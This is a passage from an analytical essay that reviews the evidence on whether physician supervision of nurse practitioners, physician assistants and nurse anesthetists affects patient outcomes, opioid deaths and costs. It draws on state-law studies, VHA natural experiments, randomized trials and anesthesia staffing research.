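Preventable hospitalizations are a better measure because they are common and depend heavily on outpatient care. In a study published in the *Journal of Health Economics* in September 2025, McMichael analyzed hospital discharges from 2010 to 2019 in 22 states, ten of which adopted full practice authority in that period. The Mackinac Center, which campaigns for the reform, reports in *Michigan would benefit from independent nurse practitioners* that these hospitalizations fell by about 5% and days in hospital fell by about 108 per 100,000 people. It converts the figure for days into 11,000 fewer hospital stays in Michigan, but for a state of about ten million residents, that figure works out to 11,000 fewer days.

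The reductions were in diabetes and other chronic conditions, and they were most consistent among privately insured patients, according to the passage quoted in the Cato Institute's *Closing primary care gap*. The patients who still went to hospital stayed longer on average. In *The Impact of Scope of Practice Laws on Healthcare*, a talk on closely related research, McMichael (2026) explained that longer stays could result from better outpatient care. If that care keeps the 20 least sick of every 100 patients out of hospital, the other 80 will be sicker on average than the full 100, and their average stay will be longer even if the reform changed nothing for them.

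Longer stays could also mean that NPs recognized serious illness too late and patients arrived in worse condition. Late diagnosis alone would increase total hospital days, but they fell, which suggests it was not the main explanation. Some patients could still have been worse off.

The talk covered seven conditions and found the clearest reductions in admissions for diabetes and high blood pressure, which NPs commonly treat and where regular medication adjustment matters. Effects were weaker for asthma and chronic lung disease. Admissions for heart failure may have risen, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell. In this analysis, the reductions were larger among Medicaid patients than in the population as a whole. *Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws and Preventable Pediatric Hospitalizations* (2026) examines the same question for children, whom McMichael's adult discharge data exclude.

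Cost studies also suggest better control of diabetes. Wallace, Bhai and Hughes (2025) found in *The effects of nurse practitioner scope of practice laws* that full practice authority reduced total health care costs for people with diabetes by about 20% in urban areas. Lower spending could come from fewer complications or from less care, so it is weaker evidence of good health than the hospital data.

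A comparison of Medicare patients found less favorable results. In *Variation in Patient Outcomes Across Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice Levels*, Li, Tahashilder and colleagues (2025) examined about 1.8 million cases from 2019, covering heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, strokes, joint replacements and hip fractures. Compared with restricted states, the odds of dying in hospital were 11% higher in full practice states that don't first require a supervised transition period and about the same in those that do. If 3% of patients died in restricted states, the higher odds would mean that about 3.3% died in full practice states without a transition period.

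Li and colleagues conclude that full authority with a transition period gives the best balance. This policy is sensible, since a new NP probably needs more help than an experienced one, but their data support it only weakly. They compared states in a single year, so they couldn't see whether deaths rose after any state changed its law. Many of the states without a transition period are also large, rural and western, where reaching a hospital can take longer. Adjusting for whether a patient lives in a rural area only partly corrects for this.

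The other results do not show care consistently improving with more supervision either. States with "reduced" practice had lower mortality than restricted states but more readmissions within 30 days. Both full practice groups had about 10% lower odds of readmission. Mortality also affects readmissions, because a patient who dies in hospital cannot be readmitted.

Studies that find no difference can be just as weak. Ortiz, Hofler and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Nurse Practitioner Practice Regulations on Rural Population Health Outcomes*, compared 77 rural clinics staffed almost entirely by NPs and found no significant difference in readmissions or preventable hospitalizations. But all the clinics were in states with reduced or restricted practice, which still limited NPs' independence. With so few clinics, the study could also have missed a meaningful difference.

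### Sicker patients move to nurse practitioners

It matters which patients start seeing NPs, because losing a supervisor is probably more dangerous for someone with diabetes and heart failure than for someone with a sore throat. Ahn used data from 2010 to 2019 from the same household survey as Traczynski and Udalova. During those years, 14 states gave NPs full authority. People with three or more chronic conditions made 0.29 more visits a year to NPs after the change, a 46% increase. Healthier people's visits to NPs did not change significantly.

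Diagnoses of chronic disease also rose. Among people with up to two conditions, the chance of having an arthritis diagnosis increased by 2.2 percentage points. People with three or more conditions had a larger increase in diabetes diagnoses. NPs may have found diseases that would otherwise have gone untreated, or they may have overdiagnosed.

But people did not feel healthier. Among those with up to two conditions, average scores for physical and mental health fell by 0.61 and 0.50 points a year on scales from 0 to 100. Ahn does not consider these declines clinically substantial. Emergency visits rose by only 0.01 to 0.02 per person a year, with no evidence of more hospitalizations. NPs prescribed more medication, and Ahn found little evidence that they followed guidelines on antibiotics.

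The paper's abstract reports that self-reported health declines, while Ahn's plain-language summary, *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?* (2026), describes more disease detection "without improving health scores". The summary's description seems fairer. Most of the people whose scores fell were not those who moved to NPs, so worse care from NPs is unlikely to explain the decline. For the same reason, the extra arthritis diagnoses in the healthier group may not have come from NPs. The survey data also identify NPs poorly, because the survey groups them with registered nurses and some patients call an NP "the doctor".

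*Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States* (Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) also used this survey. Many states extend NPs' powers one at a time over several years, which makes it hard to say when supervision ended. To avoid this problem, Fitzpatrick and colleagues looked for states that made one major change, with no others in the four years before or the two years after. Seven states qualified, but data limitations left only Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota.

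Primary care visits to NPs rose slightly in these three states, but the increase was not statistically significant after adjustment for local conditions. Total emergency visits did not differ significantly from those in other states, and differences in patients' ability to carry out daily activities were negligible. According to the paper's highlights, full authority nonetheless "boosts access, utilization, and patient outcomes". The estimates show at most a small improvement, and three states are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

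Of three analyses of the same survey, one found fewer emergency visits, one found slightly more, and one found no clear change. They cover different years and states, and Traczynski and Udalova's predates the newer statistical corrections. The effect on emergency care is probably small, and its direction is unclear from this survey.

### Opioids

Currie, Li and Schnell found the clearest evidence of harm. Their paper, revised in January 2026, covers prescriptions from 2006 to 2018 and focuses on 11 states that let NPs prescribe controlled drugs without a physician. After the change, the average general practice physician wrote 24 more opioid prescriptions a year, an increase of 8.6%. Physicians also prescribed opioids together with benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, 12.7% more often. Federal guidelines advise against this combination because it can stop a patient's breathing.

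Deaths involving prescription opioids rose by 10.3 per million people a year, or 22%. That is about one death for every 4,000 additional prescriptions. Currie and colleagues found a very similar rate in separate research on the risk of a single opioid prescription, which makes the result more credible. The effects on prescribing barely changed when they used two of the newer methods for analyzing states that reform at different times.

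They explain the increase by competition. In their model, a physician chooses how freely to prescribe, which they call *x*. Freer prescribing attracts more patients, *N(x)*, but the physician gets less satisfaction from each one, *u(x)*, because some of the prescriptions are bad medicine. The physician maximizes *N(x)* × *u(x)*, and the best choice satisfies

*N′(x) / N(x) = −u′(x) / u(x)*.

At this point, prescribing slightly more freely would increase the number of patients and reduce satisfaction per patient by the same proportion. When NPs can prescribe alone, each physician has fewer patients, and those patients can more easily go elsewhere. *N(x)* falls and *N′(x)* rises, so the left side becomes larger and the physician prescribes more freely to keep patients.

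Other results fit this explanation. The increase was larger where there were more NPs per physician. Physicians in specialties that don't compete with NPs did not change their prescribing, and prescribing of drugs that the new laws didn't affect changed little. General practice physicians also had fewer office visits, so seeing more patients doesn't explain why they prescribed more.

The average NP also wrote about 12 more opioid prescriptions a year, a 14% increase, although this estimate is less certain. Part of that increase may have occurred because supervision had restrained NPs' prescribing. But physicians wrote far more of the additional prescriptions, because there were many more of them and each already prescribed more. Currie and colleagues could not determine whose prescriptions led to the deaths, but they think much of the increase likely came from physicians.

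A legislature should count these deaths regardless of who wrote the prescriptions, but they are much weaker evidence that supervisors had been catching NPs' errors. If the explanation is right, the requirement protected some patients by shielding physicians from competition, and a state could address the harm by regulating opioid prescribing directly.

Other research found no increase. *High-Risk Opioid Prescribing and Nurse Practitioner Independence* (Cusimano and Maestas, 2024) compared six states that gave NPs independence between 2014 and 2019 with ten neighboring states that did not. It used monthly insurance claims and counted prescriptions from all clinicians, so patients moving from physicians to NPs would not distort the total. In the two years after independence, the overall rate of opioid prescribing did not change. The rate of prescriptions that were unusually strong, lasted more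 than a week or overlapped with a sedative or similar drug did not change either.

Cusimano and Maestas's estimate for all opioids is precise enough to make an increase of more than about 2.5% unlikely in the population they studied. Currie and colleagues found a 7.6% increase across all prescribers. The results may differ because the studies covered different periods and populations. Most of the reforms in Currie and colleagues' main analysis came earlier, when doctors were less cautious about opioids. Cusimano and Maestas studied adults who kept the same private insurance coverage for six years, and as they acknowledge, someone who became addicted and lost a job would drop out of the data. Both results could therefore be right if the danger was greatest when opioids were easy to get and among people without stable insurance.

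The conflict with Alexander and Schnell is harder to explain. They too found that opioid prescriptions rose, but deaths related to mental health, which in their measure include overdoses, seemed to fall. Their data cover 1990 to 2014, so they miss some of the later reforms. Better treatment of depression may also have prevented some deaths while additional opioids caused others.

If McMichael's estimate were right, the reform would prevent 120 amenable deaths per million people, far more than the 10 additional opioid deaths. But that estimate is the less believable of the two, so the comparison offers little reassurance.

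### The evidence on physician assistants

Much less research covers PAs. Apart from McMichael's estimate of deaths, lawmakers have had little evidence to use, as New Hampshire's experience shows. In July 2024, the state stopped requiring a written collaboration agreement for PAs who work where a physician is on staff. PAs elsewhere in the state need an agreement until they have 8,000 hours of clinical practice, and through 2026 the more experienced ones need a waiver from the medical board to work without one. The same law set up a committee of legislators to study, among other things, patient safety in states that had relaxed or dropped the requirement.

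The New Hampshire General Court's *Final Report of the Committee to Research Physician Assistant Scope of Practice* (2024) concludes that safety and quality had not declined in states that dropped the requirement. The committee met three times, and its clerk was a physician assistant. At the first meeting, the chair said that members would not reargue the law. The state's medical society and two physicians raised concerns about safety, but the committee received no data showing that patients had fared worse.

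The only research on PAs' safety that the report describes is a 2023 study that found no increase in malpractice cases against PAs. The study has the same weaknesses as the malpractice evidence on NPs, and fewer states had changed their PA laws. The report also notes that New Hampshire's NPs had practiced without agreements for more than three decades with no sign of harm, but this is only indirect evidence about PAs, whose training is different. The committee could fairly have said that nobody had shown it evidence of harm, which is a much weaker claim than that no harm occurred.

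### Easier access can hide worse care

When a state drops the requirement, more people get care, because NPs can work where no physician is available to sign an agreement. Each visit may also be less safe, because nobody checks the NP's work. Difference-in-differences estimates the sum of these and any other effects, so better access can hide a decline in safety.

Suppose a state has 1,000 people with diabetes. Under the supervision requirement, 600 get regular care and 5% of them are hospitalized each year, compared with 15% of the 400 without care. That is 30 plus 60, or 90 hospitalizations. After the state drops the requirement, 800 people get care, but the care is worse without supervision, and 6% of them, or 48, are hospitalized. Another 30 of the 200 still without care are hospitalized, so the total falls to 78. Researchers comparing the totals would correctly report that the reform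 reduced hospitalizations. But if care had stayed as good as before, the total would have been 70, so the loss of supervision caused eight hospitalizations that researchers could not detect from the totals.

Access seems to matter a good deal, since the benefits found by Alexander and Schnell and by McMichael were larger in underserved or rural areas, where people have the most to gain from another clinician. The average result is therefore weak evidence of how patients fare when they already had a doctor and now see an unsupervised NP instead. Direct comparisons of NPs and physicians address that question better, and not all of them favor NPs. For example, Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, found more preventable hospitalizations among patients assigned to NPs in emergency departments run by the Veterans Health Administration.

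For a legislature, the combined effect is usually the right one to consider, because the law can't increase access without reducing oversight. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to supervise when access will stay the same. For example, states that dropped the requirement had fewer hospitalizations, but a hospital that already employs enough NPs can't conclude from this that ending chart review would be harmless.

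The reforms may also have removed little real supervision, as the North Carolina survey suggests. McMichael (2025), in *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*, found that NPs and PAs generally did not change how they cared for patients after states relaxed their laws. Cusimano and Maestas similarly suggest, to explain their own result, that independence may have reduced paperwork while NPs kept consulting physicians as before. They add that physicians may not have supervised carefully in the first place.

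Some supervision also continues after the law changes, because employers can still require it and several states that changed their laws, including New York and Virginia, kept the requirement for less experienced NPs. Estimates from these states therefore mostly reflect the effect of dropping supervision for experienced NPs, who probably needed it least.

McMichael and Markowitz classify state laws without considering details such as chart-review quotas, because there are too many minor rules to track and full practice authority makes them irrelevant. Under their system, a state where physicians must read 20% of charts counts the same as one that requires only a signed agreement. This is reasonable for studying full practice authority, but studies that use this classification can't show whether reading 20% of charts protects patients better than reading none.

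## Is the delegated work as good as the supervisor's own?

In emergency departments, physicians' patients do somewhat better on average than the patients of NPs who work without supervision. In primary care, researchers have found little or no difference. People on each side of the debate cite these results as evidence about supervision, but both compare NPs with physicians and don't measure the effect of supervision.

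Suppose that 12 of every 1,000 patients of unsupervised NPs have a preventable hospitalization, compared with 10 of every 1,000 patients of physicians. That difference is a skill gap. Now suppose that physicians start supervising the NPs. If they sign the charts without reading them, the NPs' rate stays at 12, and supervision has no effect despite the gap. If they catch some of the NPs' mistakes in time, the rate might fall to 11. A researcher can measure the effect of supervision only by comparing supervised NPs with unsupervised ones.

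The skill gap still matters because without it, a second reader might catch slips, but another NP could do that just as well, and the law would have little reason to require a physician.

### A natural experiment in veterans' hospitals

The best evidence of a gap comes from Chan and Chen (*American Economic Review*, 2026). In December 2016, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the federal health system for veterans, let its NPs practice without physician supervision, regardless of state law. Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 of its emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020. The patients saw 156 NPs and 1,348 physicians.

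The departments gave NPs younger and healthier patients than they gave physicians, so a simple comparison of outcomes is weak evidence about the quality of care. In that comparison, 0.8% of the NPs' patients had a preventable hospitalization in the next 30 days, compared with 1.4% of the physicians' patients.

To avoid this problem, Chan and Chen used the staff schedule. Departments usually set it months in advance, so the number of NPs on duty on a given day should be unrelated to who falls ill that day. Departments had no NP on duty on 38% of days, one on 47%, and two or more on the rest. Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same department at similar times of the year, week and day, when different numbers of NPs were on duty.

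Each additional NP raised a patient's chance of seeing an NP instead of a physician by 18.6 percentage points. It also raised the rate of preventable hospitalization among all patients by 0.047 percentage points. For every 10,000 patients, then, one more NP on duty moved 1,860 patients from physicians to NPs, and 4.7 more patients had a preventable hospitalization. If the extra NP affected patients only by treating some of them, all 4.7 must come from those 1,860. The effect of seeing an NP is therefore

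0.047 / 0.186 ≈ 0.25 percentage points,

or one more preventable hospitalization for every 400 patients. Economists call the number of NPs on duty an "instrument", because it shifts patients between NPs and physicians for reasons unrelated to their health.

This calculation would be wrong if sicker patients came on days with more NPs. Chan and Chen found no such pattern in patients' age, existing illnesses or predicted risk of death. Their results also barely changed when they adjusted for 256 combinations of patient characteristics.

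The calculation would also be wrong if the extra NP changed care in some other way. Each additional NP replaced only about a third of a physician, so the departments had more staff on those days. But more staff should help patients, which would tend to make the NPs look better than they were.

### How large the gap was

Patients who saw an NP stayed about 18 minutes (11%) longer in the emergency department, and their care there cost $66 (7%) more. Their rate of preventable hospitalization was higher by 20% of the average rate. This last estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from almost zero to about 40%.

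Chan and Chen found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days. By their estimate, seeing an NP is unlikely to have raised the death rate by more than about a tenth, and may have lowered it. All these estimates apply to patients whom a department might send to either an NP or a physician, and these patients were healthier than average.

The NPs practiced like clinicians who were less sure of the diagnosis. They requested consults 11% more often than physicians, CT scans 8% more often and X-rays 7% more often. They prescribed 20% fewer opioids, which can harm a patient who shouldn't have them, and 6% more antibiotics for respiratory and urinary infections, where failing to treat a patient who needs them is dangerous. Even so, their patients with these infections were more likely to return with an infection.

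Experience narrowed the gap in length of stay but not the gap in preventable hospitalizations. Among NPs and physicians who had each seen about 100 more cases of a patient's condition, the gap in length of stay was about half as large. The lack of change in preventable hospitalizations casts some doubt on laws in states that require supervision only for an NP's first few thousand hours, because those laws assume that experience makes up for shorter training. However, the data count only cases since 2017, so an NP with twenty years' experience could be classed as inexperienced.

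The cost gap was smaller for simpler cases. When patients were grouped into quarters by number of existing illnesses, NPs' care cost 7% more than physicians' in the second-lowest quarter and 12% more in the highest. For patients with the most dangerous diagnoses, it cost 25% more.

Preventable hospitalizations followed the opposite pattern, with NPs' patients having more of them among the less complex cases but not significantly more among the most complex. For the most dangerous diagnoses, NPs' patients had fewer, probably because NPs were 26 percentage points more likely to admit them straight away. It therefore isn't clear that simple cases are the ones that can safely go without review, although they are the ones where NPs add the least cost.

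### Many nurse practitioners outperform physicians

Chan and Chen also estimated each clinician's effect on the total cost of a case, including the emergency visit, any admission and any preventable hospitalization afterwards. A randomly chosen NP had lower costs than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. Within the same profession, the difference in costs between clinicians at the 25th and 75th percentiles was about three times the average difference between the professions.

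The 38% figure is about costs, so it doesn't mean that 38% of NPs are safer than the physician next to them. The figure would also fall to 28% if the average gap across all patients were twice as large as the one Chan and Chen measured. Still, a law that chooses supervisors by profession will often put a weaker clinician in charge of a stronger one. The weaker clinician may catch some mistakes, since two people rarely miss all the same ones, but that supports getting a second opinion from anyone competent, whatever their profession.

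Choosing supervisors by skill instead would be difficult. Within each profession, the more productive clinicians did not earn more or get harder cases, which suggests that the departments didn't know who they were or didn't act on that knowledge.

### Did the physicians on duty help?

The NPs had no legal supervisor, but VHA emergency department leaders told Chan and Chen that at least one physician must be on duty at all times, so an NP with a hard case could have asked for help. NPs who work with no physician nearby might do worse.

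If the NPs relied on the physicians around them, their patients should have done better when those physicians were better. Chan and Chen tested this with about 148,000 visits to NPs on days when one NP and at least one physician were working. They rated each physician by the risk-adjusted survival of that physician's own patients. The NPs' patients had about the same length of stay, cost, and rates of admission, death and preventable hospitalization however good the physicians on duty were.

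Chan and Chen also checked whether NPs took up physicians' time. Patients who arrived between 5 and 8 a.m. usually saw a physician, because the NPs hadn't started work, but many were still there when the NPs came in. If the NPs had often interrupted the physicians with questions, these patients' visits should have been longer on days with NPs, but Chan and Chen found no sign of this. The NPs did seek advice, judging by the extra consults, but consults typically came from specialists outside the department.

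These results suggest that having a better physician in the building did not noticeably improve the NPs' work. They are weak evidence about supervision, because no physician had a duty to review the NPs' cases, and the NPs may not have asked for advice. A physician whose patients do well may also be a poor adviser, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit. The findings are more relevant to state rules that require only that a physician be available.

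The study covers only the period after the VHA stopped requiring oversight in December 2016, so it also can't show whether the gap was smaller under the requirement. In an interview with Smith, in *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, Chan said researchers should test whether further training or decision support would narrow the gap, and "whether collaboration or supervision helps".

### Primary care for veterans

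Evidence from the same health system is different for primary care. Currie and Zhang (2025), in *Doing More with Less*, studied about 803,000 male veterans who were new to VHA primary care between 2005 and early 2017. Software assigned new patients to the clinicians with the most unused capacity, so within a clinic, whether a patient got a physician, an NP or a PA was close to random.

Currie and Zhang rated 7,548 clinicians by what happened to their patients over the next three years. A clinician scored well if few patients had a preventable hospitalization, or went to a hospital or emergency department for mental health or circulatory problems. The ratings compare clinicians only with others in the same clinic, so working in a poor area doesn't lower a clinician's rating.

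In the 2022 version of the paper, physicians scored about 0.1 standard deviations below NPs and PAs. That converts to roughly 3% to 4% fewer of these hospital visits for NPs' and PAs' patients. The difference is small, and Currie and Zhang suggest it may reflect which NPs the VHA chose to lead primary care teams. The NPs' and PAs' patients were also slightly younger and got slightly fewer diagnoses of heart and metabolic disease at their first visits. The comparison controls for the number of patients each clinician saw. It is good evidence that NPs and PAs did not do much worse than physicians, but weak evidence that they did better.

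However, the NPs and PAs in this study mostly worked under oversight. Chan and Chen point out that almost all of the study's patients enrolled before the VHA gave NPs independence, and that PAs never had it during the period. Currie and Zhang describe all three professions as having full authority to diagnose and prescribe. Both descriptions can be true, because a person can diagnose and prescribe while a physician remains responsible for overseeing them. Neither paper measures how closely physicians oversaw the NPs and PAs.

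The two studies together do not show that supervision closes the gap between NPs and physicians. NPs without supervision did worse than physicians in the first study, and NPs with supervision did not in the second. But the first study covers emergencies, and the second covers years of routine care, in which a clinician can correct a mistake at the next visit. The second study also includes PAs, and the VHA may have chosen its primary care NPs more carefully. Any of these differences could explain the results even if supervision had no effect.

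### The randomized trials

Trials that randomly assign patients to nurses or doctors avoid the problem of nurses getting healthier patients. *Nurses as substitutes for doctors in primary care* (Laurant, van der Biezen and colleagues, 2018), a systematic review published by Cochrane, includes 18 of these trials, three of them from the United States.

Nurses' patients had slightly better blood pressure and were slightly more satisfied than doctors' patients, and most other health results were similar. The nurses probably spent longer with each patient, which could explain some of this. In the eight trials that reported deaths, with 36,529 participants, about 4.8 per 1,000 patients died under nurses' care and 6.3 per 1,000 under doctors' care. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 43% fewer deaths with nurses to 3% more. Laurant and colleagues rated the certainty of this result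 as low, partly because the trials covered very different kinds of patients.

Many of the trials were small. According to Chan and Chen, some compared fewer than ten NPs with fewer than ten physicians, so one unusually good or bad clinician could change the result. They quote the review's first edition, *Substitution of doctors by nurses in primary care* (2005), which reported that only one of its trials was large enough to test whether care was equivalent. Most trials in that edition also followed patients for a year or less, which is too short to reveal much of the harm from problems such as poorly controlled blood pressure. The newer edition includes longer trials, and those that reported deaths followed patients for an average of 21 months.

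By a rough estimate, a trial would need about 65,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase in preventable hospitalizations that Chan and Chen found, from about 1.2% to 1.5%. That is more than the combined enrollment of the eight trials that reported deaths. A trial with a few hundred patients could easily find "no difference" when a difference of this size exists.

Hospital trials are more numerous but also small. Butler, Kirwan and colleagues (2026), in *Substitution of nurses for physicians in the hospital setting*, found little to no difference between nurses and physicians. According to Cochrane's summary, the review covers 82 randomized studies with over 28,000 patients in 20 countries, or about 340 patients per study. The studies took place in inpatient units and outpatient clinics, in specialties such as cardiology, diabetes and cancer. A nurse who follows patients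 with a known disease does a different job from an NP who sees a new patient with chest pain.

In many of the primary care trials, nurses could get support or advice from a doctor, and hospital nurses may take over a doctor's work independently or under supervision. The trials are therefore reasonably good evidence that nurses who can consult a doctor can provide care about as good as a doctor's, but they can't show whether the nurses needed the doctor.

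These findings could all be right. A gap in quality is more likely when patients arrive with undiagnosed and possibly urgent problems than in routine care for known conditions. Chan told Smith that the emergency findings might not apply to primary care.

### How the two professions read the evidence

The American Medical Association treats Chan and Chen's study as support for physician-led care. In *Nurse practitioners’ care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED*, the association's news editor, O'Reilly, emphasizes that the NPs in this study were unsupervised, whereas many earlier studies covered NPs who collaborated with physicians. This is a fair point about the earlier studies. O'Reilly also cites physicians' longer training and describes the association's work with more than 40 medical societies to defeat bills that would expand NPs' powers.

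A hypothetical policy in which NPs treat a quarter of all VHA emergency patients, instead of none, would cost an estimated $129 million a year. This estimate subtracts what the VHA would save on salaries if each NP replaced one physician. Without the salary savings, the estimate is $197 million, with a plausible range from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million. The article's summary says that NPs increased medical spending in the VHA by $129 million, but that figure is the estimate for the hypothetical policy.

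The larger problem is applying this study to supervision. Chan and Chen's estimates suggest how patient outcomes would change if a hospital replaced an NP with a physician. They also provide a rough target for improvement when the hospital keeps the NP and has a physician review some of the charts, but they don't show how much of that improvement the review would achieve.

Nurses' organizations criticized the study when it was still a working paper. Brooks (2023), in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*, reports AANP's objection that results from 156 NPs can't apply to all NPs in emergency departments. Chan and Chen have since found similar results in a larger sample of 491 NPs in 110 departments, though all of these NPs also worked for the VHA. The president of an association of emergency NPs objected that the unadjusted data didn't support the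 conclusions. That is true, but the unadjusted data favor NPs because NPs saw healthier patients.

AANP holds that NPs' care is comparable in quality to physicians'. Its discussion paper *Literature on Quality of NP Practice* cites a review of 117 systematic reviews, in which no outcome consistently favored care by other clinicians. It also cites a study of about 806,000 VHA primary care patients, which found no significant differences in control of blood sugar, cholesterol or blood pressure. This much evidence makes a large gap in routine care unlikely.

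But much of this evidence isn't about full practice authority. The study of 806,000 patients used data from 2010 to 2012, several years before the VHA let NPs practice independently. NPs who got good results with a physician overseeing them might not do as well without one. Worse results from unsupervised NPs also can't establish that a supervisor would have helped.

Brooks noticed in 2023 that neither Chan and Chen's paper nor the emergency care studies that the American Association of Nurse Practitioners offered in reply compared independent nurse practitioners with supervised ones.

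## Does closer supervision help where it has been tested?

Anesthesia comes closer to the missing comparison because researchers have studied both the removal of a supervision rule and the number of patients each supervisor covers. Removing the rule had no visible effect on patients, but it also barely changed how they got anesthesia. Patients whose supervisor covered more operations at once had more complications. In two randomized hospital trials, having a senior physician present more often made no significant difference.

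### Opting out of supervision in anesthesia

The federal government nearly dropped its requirement that physicians supervise nurse anesthetists. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, recount that in December 1997 the agency that runs Medicare proposed leaving the question to state law, and later cited a lack of evidence for the federal requirement. Anesthesiologists, who are physicians, opposed the change. The government issued a final rule in January 2001 and then delayed it. According to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001), officials wanted to consider letting governors decide and setting up a prospective study, which would follow patients from then on. A new rule published that November withdrew the January rule and kept the requirement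 except in states whose governor opts out.

The *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt Outs* (2026), from the nurse anesthetists' association AANA, says the governor's letter to Medicare must attest that opting out is in the state's best interests. Opting out must also be consistent with state law. According to *Assessing the impact of state “opt-out” policy on access to and costs*, most of the early opt-out states gave better access as their main reason, and most were sparsely populated.

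Becker's ASC Review's *The 27 states where CRNAs don't need physician supervision* counts the states that have currently opted out of the federal supervision rule. An opt-out takes effect as soon as the governor submits a letter. The title slightly overstates its effect, because a state that has opted out can still require supervision under its own law.

Dulisse and Cromwell studied the first fourteen states to opt out. Their 5% sample of Medicare patients from 1999 to 2005 included 481,440 hospital stays for surgery, 68,744 of them in the opt-out states. Of those, 41,868 came before the state opted out. They looked at deaths in hospital and seven kinds of complication, such as a collapsed lung or respiratory failure after surgery.

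Neither death rates nor complication rates got significantly worse after states opted out. Dulisse and Cromwell compared each group with patients of anesthesiologists working alone in the other states. In opt-out states, patients of nurse anesthetists working without an anesthesiologist had 35% lower odds of dying than that comparison group before the opt-out and 31% lower odds afterwards. Their odds of a complication were 20% lower before and 19% lower afterwards.

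Patients of anesthesiologists in the opt-out states also had lower odds of dying than those elsewhere, even before the opt-out, so these figures don't mean that nurses were safer than anesthesiologists. Something else about these mostly rural states probably explains much of the difference, such as patients with difficult conditions traveling to large urban hospitals in other states.

The opt-outs, which let hospitals drop supervision but don't require them to, also seem to have had little effect on who gave the anesthesia. Between 1999 and 2005, the share of operations in which a nurse worked without an anesthesiologist rose from 17.6% to 22.5% in opt-out states and from 7% to 12% in the other states, an increase of about 5 percentage points in both groups.

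The supervision that the law removed was often slight. When a nurse worked without an anesthesiologist, the legal supervisor was usually the surgeon, and Dulisse and Cromwell note that surgeons largely defer to the anesthetist during the operation. Losing a surgeon's supervision was therefore unlikely to cause many deaths, and we can learn very little from the result about the effect of losing an anesthesiologist.

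The study would probably also have missed a moderate increase in deaths. By a rough calculation from its published figures, about 6,000 patients received anesthesia from a nurse working without an anesthesiologist after their state opted out, and around 130 of them died. With so few deaths, the study was more likely than not to miss a 20% increase. And since very few surgical deaths result from the anesthetic, even doubling those deaths would barely change the total.

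The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Summary of Research Studies Comparing Anesthesia Professionals* (2015) points out that the nurse anesthetists' association funded the research. The society also objects that Dulisse and Cromwell did not adequately account for how sick the patients were. The study lacked the standard score for a patient's health before surgery and used age, sex, race and the complexity of the procedure instead. This is a serious problem for any comparison of nurses with anesthesiologists, who took on more complex procedures. It matters less for comparing nurses' patients before and after an opt-out, which would mislead only if those patients had become healthier or sicker at about the same time.

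The American Society of Anesthesiologists prefers an older study by Silber and colleagues, published in 2000. The society's *MFTM Research Summary* (2020) says the study found that an anesthesiologist's involvement prevented almost seven deaths for every 1,000 patients who had a complication. AANA's *Quality of care* objects that the study did not establish who gave the anesthetic in most of the cases without an anesthesiologist's direction, and that deaths within 30 days of surgery mostly reflect other parts of a patient's care. Both are good objections, though the second also applies to Dulisse and Cromwell, who counted deaths in hospital from any cause. The Medicare agency concluded that the study could not show how nurse anesthetists perform with or without supervision.

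According to AANA's summary, Negrusa and colleagues (2016) analyzed far more data, 5.7 million private insurance claims from 2011 and 2012. They found that the odds of an anesthesia complication did not differ by how tightly state law restricted nurse anesthetists, or by whether the anesthesia was provided by a nurse alone, an anesthesiologist alone or both together. Finding no difference in a sample this large makes a big difference in risk less likely. But because the study compared patients over only two years, it had the same problem with sicker patients going to anesthesiologists and could show little about what happens when a state changes its law.

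The 2014 Cochrane review *Physician anaesthetists versus nurse anaesthetists for surgical patients*, by Lewis and colleagues, covers six non-randomized studies with about 1.56 million patients. Some found lower mortality when nurses worked independently than when an anesthesiologist supervised them, and others found the reverse. Four of the six had funding that could have influenced the results. Lewis and colleagues concluded that this evidence could not show whether one type of anesthesia care was better.

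AANA presents this conclusion as a failure to find support for anesthesiologists' claims of better care. That is accurate, but the review doesn't support the claim that the two are equally safe either. Later reviews have not resolved the question. *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* found only five relevant studies of anesthesia, with conflicting results. *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a British review, describes the American evidence as contradictory and attributes this to the difficulty of adjusting for differences between patients.

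### How many rooms can one anesthesiologist cover?

Anesthesiologists often direct several nurse anesthetists at once, moving between operating rooms while each nurse stays with a patient throughout. Researchers can therefore compare patients who had the same kind of clinician beside them but different amounts of supervision.

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality*, used anesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times for each case at 23 American hospitals to calculate how many operations, on average, a patient's anesthesiologist was covering during that patient's surgery. They then matched patients so that the groups had similar health, operations and hospitals, which left 578,815 adults who had major surgery between 2010 and 2017. They counted how many died within 30 days or had at least one of six kinds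 of serious complication.

When the anesthesiologist covered more than one and up to two operations, 5.06% of patients died or had such a complication. The rate was 5.25% with up to three operations and 5.75% with up to four, or about one more patient harmed for every 145 with up to four operations than with up to two. The odds were 15% higher with up to four operations than with up to two, and the data are compatible with an increase of 9% to 21%.

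Burns and colleagues did not assign the workloads, so something else could explain the difference. Hospitals may give an anesthesiologist four rooms mainly when the patients look straightforward. If the matching missed some of this, heavy coverage is more dangerous than it appears. But a hospital that is short of anesthesiologists on a given day may also be short of ward nurses, which would make heavy coverage look worse than it is. The complications include infections and urinary problems, which an anesthesiologist can do only so much to prevent. The University of Michigan's press release, *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload*, says heavier coverage "led to" more harm, but a matched comparison cannot establish that the coverage caused it.

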